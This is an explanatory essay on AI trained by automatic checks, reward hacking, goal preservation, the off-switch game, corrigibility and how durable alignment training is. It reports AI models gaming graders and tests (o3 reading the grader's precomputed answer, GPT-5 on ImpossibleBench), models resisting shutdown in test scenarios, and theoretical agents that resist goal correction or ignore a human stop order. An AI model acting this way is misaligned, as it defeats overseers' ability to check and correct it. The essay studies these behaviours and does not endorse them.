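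Language models now also learn from automatic checks of their answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a model write small programming puzzles and then try to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle was highest if the model could solve it only occasionally, and zero if it always or never solved it, which kept the difficulty near the limit of the model's ability.

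Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, both of these systems started from base models trained on human text. The checker removed the need for human solutions only in the last stage of training. Whatever the base models had absorbed about people remained, and a mathematics checker provides no training signal to change it.

### What a proof checker can settle

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently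 written checker also found no errors.

No person could have read 17 million lines in a day. The check did not depend on people finding the argument convincing, so even if every mathematician had shared a mistaken intuition about prime numbers, the result of the check would have been the same.

The proof checkers could not establish whether the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, which is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. If somebody had accidentally written a version that applied only to a region with no zeros, it would have been trivially true, and a short proof of it would have passed every test. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore certifies four things: experts had vetted the statement, the files compiled, two tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted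 statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere.

Three of those four steps are mechanical. The first step required people who knew what the theorem was supposed to be about. They could do it well because the statement is short and the subject is old. A specification for "a good hospital" or "a fair interview" would be far harder to check.

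The check also doesn't show why the theorem is true. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen steps it didn't prove.

### Research judgement without a checker

Deciding which research is worth doing has no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident of a clear difference. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts.

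That estimate comes from an indirect comparison. For each pair, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from two researchers who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion, then checked whether those scores put the proposals in the same order as the first researcher had. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Before the discussions, and without any selection of confident answers, researchers had agreed only 53% of the time, so making the labels usable took a lot of work. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had also been given few resources.

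The models' errors were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered their original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

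Models that did well on other tasks did not reliably do well on this one. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the models' ranking means little.

AI does much better at research when results can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. A separate program wrote the code, so the comparison tested only how well they chose and interpreted experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

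Checkability may explain part of the difference, since training can reward a model for a measured result far more easily than for good judgement. But the two tests also cover different subjects, and *TASTE* counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with a researcher, even if the researcher was mistaken. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers published the following year, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would count against the model. It found that the proposals matched the published work in broad direction but fell far behind it on concrete approaches.

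Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the view that choosing the goal is the harder part to automate, though the evidence comes from comparisons with one scholar. The LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, concludes that people can hand over tasks with an easily verified score, but still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

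### When passing the check is the goal

A checker can replace biased human examples, but training then rewards whatever the checker accepts. Any gap between that and what people wanted is an objective bias, like the one seen in over-optimised reward models. The gap is large for software tests, because a program can pass by recognising the test cases and printing the expected answers. It is almost zero for a proof checker, as long as the statement being proved is the right one.

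Harder tasks make this worse. In the formula for the best policy under preference tuning, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had before tuning. Suppose a model solves an easy task honestly in 20% of its attempts and stumbles on a way to fool the tests in 0.1%. Both earn full reward, so after strong training about 1 success in 200 is a cheat. On a task that the model solves honestly in only 0.01% of its attempts, the same trick, found just as often, accounts for 10 of every 11 successes, even though the tests are no worse.

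Models exploit weak checks. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model got into the grading program, found the correct answer the grader had already computed, and returned it. The same year, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* from programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version.

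By at least one account, the problem persists in the latest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted, and that it "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is a commentator's impression, supported by mostly negative user feedback, and is weaker evidence than a controlled test. An AI grader is closer to a reward model than to a proof checker, so it makes more mistakes that a model can exploit.

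Better checks help, such as tests the model cannot see or alter. They resemble the precautions the Lean community took with its inert copy. But someone has to anticipate the loophole or notice it after the model has used it.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this way of learning should extend far beyond games and proofs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has used up most of the valuable human data and that AI that only imitates people cannot discover what they do not know. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. They expect future agents to learn over months or years from the effects of their actions, with rewards based on measurements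 of the world, such as a person's heart rate, an exam result or the carbon dioxide level in the air.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes goals that adapt to the user's feedback, rather than a fixed measurement. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would choose a combination of signals to reward, such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user were unhappy with the results, their feedback would adjust the combination. A small amount of human judgement could then steer a large amount of independent learning.

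There is a strong case that gathering new evidence can correct for biased data. An agent that tried different exercise plans would find out which ones worked, even if it had read myths about fitness. But each trial would take weeks, and a failed one could injure someone, so the agent could not run nearly as many trials as the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

The main objection concerns the reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that Silver and Sutton had left this problem unsolved, because an agent rewarded for satisfying its user can succeed by deceiving or manipulating the user. Heart rate and steps are also proxies, and a user can be pleased with a plan that is bad for them. The agent would learn from experience precisely what raises the user's ratings, but not whether the ratings were right, because feedback is also behaviour and cannot by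 itself distinguish what the user wants from the user's mistakes.

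## Whether a system would correct its own objective

An agent that learns from its user's ratings might one day work out that the ratings reward the wrong thing. If it could also rewrite its own objective, it could remove the bias. Whether it would do so depends on how it judges the change.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas that score how much they value each outcome. Suppose a collector wants a robot to find her a few stamps that she will love, but programs it to own as many stamps as possible. The robot later works out what she meant. It expects to end up with 100 stamps if it keeps its goal and 5 if it adopts hers. However well it understands her, it refuses to change, because it compares these futures by its present goal, which counts only stamps and not her wishes.

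The same robot would readily correct a mistaken belief. If its records exaggerate one dealer's stock, fixing them will get it more stamps. So its goal gives it a reason to remove biases in its data that leave it with fewer stamps, but no reason to remove the bias in the goal itself.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), his later statement of the argument, describes such drives as tendencies that systems act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". For example, the robot would adopt the collector's goal if a dealer offered it 200 stamps to do so, but only to get the stamps. Omohundro also expected systems to clarify their goals. In a talk on Self-Aware Systems, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a machine that has to decide how to weigh playing chess against playing checkers. Deciding this would make its goals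 consistent, but they could still be wrong.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the utility function it will have next. It values a plan by

$$V=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,u(\text{history up to step }k)\Big]$$

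where u is between 0 and 1, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves open which utility function does the scoring and which policy the agent expects to follow after the change. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | What happens to its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either policy | It adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
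| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | It may change the goal by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | It keeps the goal |

A hedonistic stamp robot would give itself a utility function that scores every outcome as 1, because its total value would then be 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, even if it owned no stamps. An ignorant robot would expect to go on collecting 100 stamps however it changed its goal, so it would be indifferent between keeping the goal, adopting the collector's and adopting a ruinous one. A realistic robot would foresee that it would collect only 5 stamps under a new goal, so it would keep the old one.

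Only the realistic agent preserves its goal, and neither of the others tends to improve it. The hedonistic agent switches to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy, while the ignorant agent could reach the right goal only by luck. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend realistic agents, but they acknowledge that such an agent would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and tried to change it. It would also resist some kinds of learning. If designers planned to replace its utility function as they learned more about what people want, each replacement would score poorly under its current one, so the agent would have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

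### How far the theorems apply to current models

The theorems assume that the agent has an explicit utility function, always chooses the best plan by its own standard, knows what each change to itself would do, and can make any change at any time. Everitt and colleagues say the last assumption overstates what agents can do. They defend perfect rationality as a limit that systems may approach as they become more intelligent.

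Today's language models do not meet most of these assumptions. A reward model helps train a chatbot, but the finished chatbot does not use it when answering. Chatbots' choices are also poor when judged by any single standard, and chatbots usually cannot edit their own parameters. When a chatbot's objective changes, it is normally because its developers have retrained it.

In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies have nevertheless sometimes behaved as if they were protecting themselves, acting against their operators to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had rewarded such behaviour in its models, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had learned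 from text prediction, including science fiction about AI. Bad behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on invented stories about well-behaved AI reduced it.

This suggests that the models were continuing a familiar story rather than calculating as the stamp robot does. But the evidence comes from one company's models, and a system trained to pursue a fixed goal for months might fit the theorems' assumptions more closely.

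### An agent that is unsure of its objective

The main proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about what it should pursue. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the objective of achieving what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Learning about the person's wishes changes the machine's beliefs but not its goal of serving the person. A realistic agent would therefore protect its ability to learn, for the same reason that the stamp robot would correct its records.

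Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3 to the person, who knows which it is. The three choices are then worth

$$\text{acting: }\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-3)=-0.5\qquad\text{stopping: }0\qquad\text{deferring: }\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(0)=1$$

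Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general, if U is the action's value and π(U) is the chance that the person allows it, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses well, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's choice gives the robot information. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth −0.25, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

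A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the person. If it is sure that the action is worth +2, acting and deferring are both worth 2, and even a small chance that the person will wrongly stop it makes acting better. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to people who make mistakes with any given probability. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and ε the chance that the person chooses wrongly. Deferring is then worth 2p(1 − ε) − 3(1 − p)ε, which gives:

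| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

If people make mistakes 10% of the time, a robot that is 90% sure will still ask them, but one that is 99% sure will not. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

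If designers respond by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, it will be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the agent is wrong about people

The robot decides whether to defer based on its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs. Suppose it is 90% sure that an action is good and thinks people choose wrongly 20% of the time. If somebody told it to stop, Bayes' rule would still give a 69% chance that the action was good, and the robot would expect to do better by ignoring them, so it acts without asking. If people are really wrong only 5% of the time, asking would have been worth about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for acting. A robot can also defer too much. If it assumes that people never err on a question they get wrong half the time, it will defer, which is worth 0.75, instead of acting, which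 is worth 1.5.

A prior that rules out the true objective is worse. If the stamp robot's prior includes only objectives that reward owning more stamps, the robot can only treat "stop buying stamps" as a mistake, however often the collector repeats it. It also cannot learn how often people err just by watching them, because behaviour alone is not enough to separate what they want from their mistakes.

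The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn this might disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself.

One reply is that an agent should sometimes stop deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction. This is true if the agent has a good model of people. But an agent with a bad model could be just as confident, and it would not change course when people objected.

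Another reply is to make the agent accept correction regardless of its own calculations. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how its models should behave and which it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* warns that models may have flawed values "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when confident in its own reasoning, although Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent.

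Askell and colleagues argue that accepting correction does little harm if the model's values are good and could prevent a disaster if they are bad. Suppose a model with good values loses one point by accepting an unnecessary correction, and a model with bad values does 1,000 points of harm if nobody can correct it. Accepting correction is then better on average if the chance of bad values is more than about one in a thousand.

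Goal preservation could help here, because a realistic agent that valued accepting correction would want to keep that value too. But training would have to instil the value, and the people in charge would have to make good corrections. Askell and colleagues recognise that an AI that always submitted to correction would depend on the intentions of whoever controlled it. Those people could correct a bias they noticed in the model but would be unlikely to correct one they shared.

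### Self-correction and written principles

Language models can sometimes reduce a bias when asked. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's models questions from the BBQ stereotype test. They asked the models to avoid stereotypes and to write about how to do so before answering. This cut the bias score of the largest, 175-billion-parameter model by 84%. The ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. The researchers did not define bias in their request, so the models relied on a concept of bias they had learned in training.

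The other two experiments show how much a model's bias depends on the request. When the models filled in pronouns for people in various occupations, the researchers could prompt the large ones to ignore employment statistics or match them almost perfectly. In a test of admissions to a law school course, the largest model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points. When asked to reason about how to avoid using race, it reversed the bias instead of removing it, favouring Black students by 7 points.

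*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concluded that models are not morally sensitive and use outside feedback poorly when correcting themselves. The later tests of Qwen3-8B are consistent with this, since asking the model to review its finished answers made them worse. Ganguli and colleagues' requests may have worked better because a person had identified the problem and told the model about it before it answered.

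Newer methods put such requests into written principles. Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026), in *Reflect*, have a model check its answer against a list of principles and revise it, without any further training. This worked especially well for reducing rare but serious violations. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles they are given. On principles not used in training, the trained models' answers won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with answers from models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with answers from models prompted to reflect without this training.

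Developers can also use revised answers as training data. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. They trained models on this advice and tested them in scenarios where an AI could reach its goal by harmful means. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the rate of harmful behaviour from about 1% to 19%. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped. In an earlier experiment, about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar scenarios lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. With examples that included more ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

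In all of this work, people supplied the standard. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different written specifications. These methods can bring a model's behaviour closer to a document, but they will also teach any bias in the document.

### Whether corrections last

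Later training can undo a correction. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from text prediction. They treat training as compressing all of a model's data at once, with the largest datasets dominating the result. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

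$$\frac{\text{change in fit to the tuning data}}{\text{change in fit to the original text}}\;\propto\;\frac{\text{size of the original text}}{\text{size of the tuning data}}$$

If the original text is a thousand times larger, the tuned behaviour therefore changes on the order of a thousand times as much.

To test this, Ji and colleagues saved versions of several Llama models at three points during tuning. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. The later versions reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

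In another experiment, they tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models tuned on more safe examples behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, and argues that the examples that differ most from what the tuned model would say do the most to return it to its earlier behavior.

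"Resist" here describes how training changes the parameters. It does not mean that the model considers a new goal and refuses it, as the stamp robot does. The second experiment trained the models directly on bad behaviour, so it does not show that they would drift back during unrelated training.

The evidence on unrelated training is more encouraging. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) trained four tuned models further on particular tasks and found that they largely kept their earlier behaviour. Training on example answers changed that behaviour more than reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did, especially in safety and factual accuracy. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that later training was meant to make the models less harmful.

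The same persistence can preserve a bias. The task-adaptation study found that the extra training did not substantially repair existing faults either. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how Llama and Qwen models answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers mostly set the models' positions, and did so early. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. When trained on different examples, the same model hardly became more neutral but moved 15 points towards supporting immigration.

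Preference tuning seldom changed these positions afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express similar values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different positions, preference tuning did change the model's values.

### Whether values can be revised from within

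The stamp robot has only one value, so it has no other value to judge that one by. People have many values and can use some of them to criticise others. Reflective equilibrium is a well-known account of how they do this. Freivogel recounts in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* that Nelson Goodman proposed it in 1955 and John Rawls named it in 1971. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with principles meant to explain those judgements. When the two conflict, they adjust whichever seems less credible, and continue until everything fits together.

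Suppose a manager at the invented company believes that she should hire on ability alone and that she was right to reject most applicants with employment gaps. She then learns that those applicants scored as well as everyone else on the company's tests. She could conclude that the rejections were unfair. Or she could stand by the rejections and change her principle, deciding that commitment also matters and that a gap shows a lack of it. Either change would make her beliefs consistent. If her prejudice is stronger than her principle, she will probably change her principle to one that supports the prejudice.

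Critics of reflective equilibrium object that the method only makes a starting bias coherent. Two people who start with different judgements could also reach equilibrium with incompatible principles. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the end point as beliefs we are no longer inclined to revise, and presents the method as an account of justification rather than truth.

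One response is to start only from considered judgements, made calmly and with enough information. Many philosophers take this approach, though the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a permissive view that admits any opinion. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that background theories and other people's beliefs can then remove prejudice from these judgements. The manager might read research on why people leave work, or talk to applicants who had been caring for a sick parent. Either could give her good reason to doubt that a gap shows a lack of commitment. This is a convincing defence of the method, but much of the correction comes from outside her original beliefs.

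Researchers have applied reflective equilibrium to language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares human preference data to judgements and a written constitution to principles, and notes that some current methods fall short because their principles cannot change in response to the judgements. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* connects reflective equilibrium with the search for labels that fit together. In its tests with political statements, the labels that fitted together matched political leaning better than truth, a weakness that critics would expect. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may also produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains", or retreat to abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests should give way.

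A language model is better placed than the stamp robot to revise its values, because it has learned from text in which people argue against one another's prejudices. Askell and colleagues hope Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium, endorsing its core values after careful thought, because they expect merely imposed values to be brittle. But training on the constitution also shapes the judgement Claude would use to assess it, and a model trained on a worse document might endorse that one too. A model's agreement with its constitution is therefore weak evidence that the constitution is right. Disagreement that survived such training would be more informative, and Askell and colleagues say they want to know about it.
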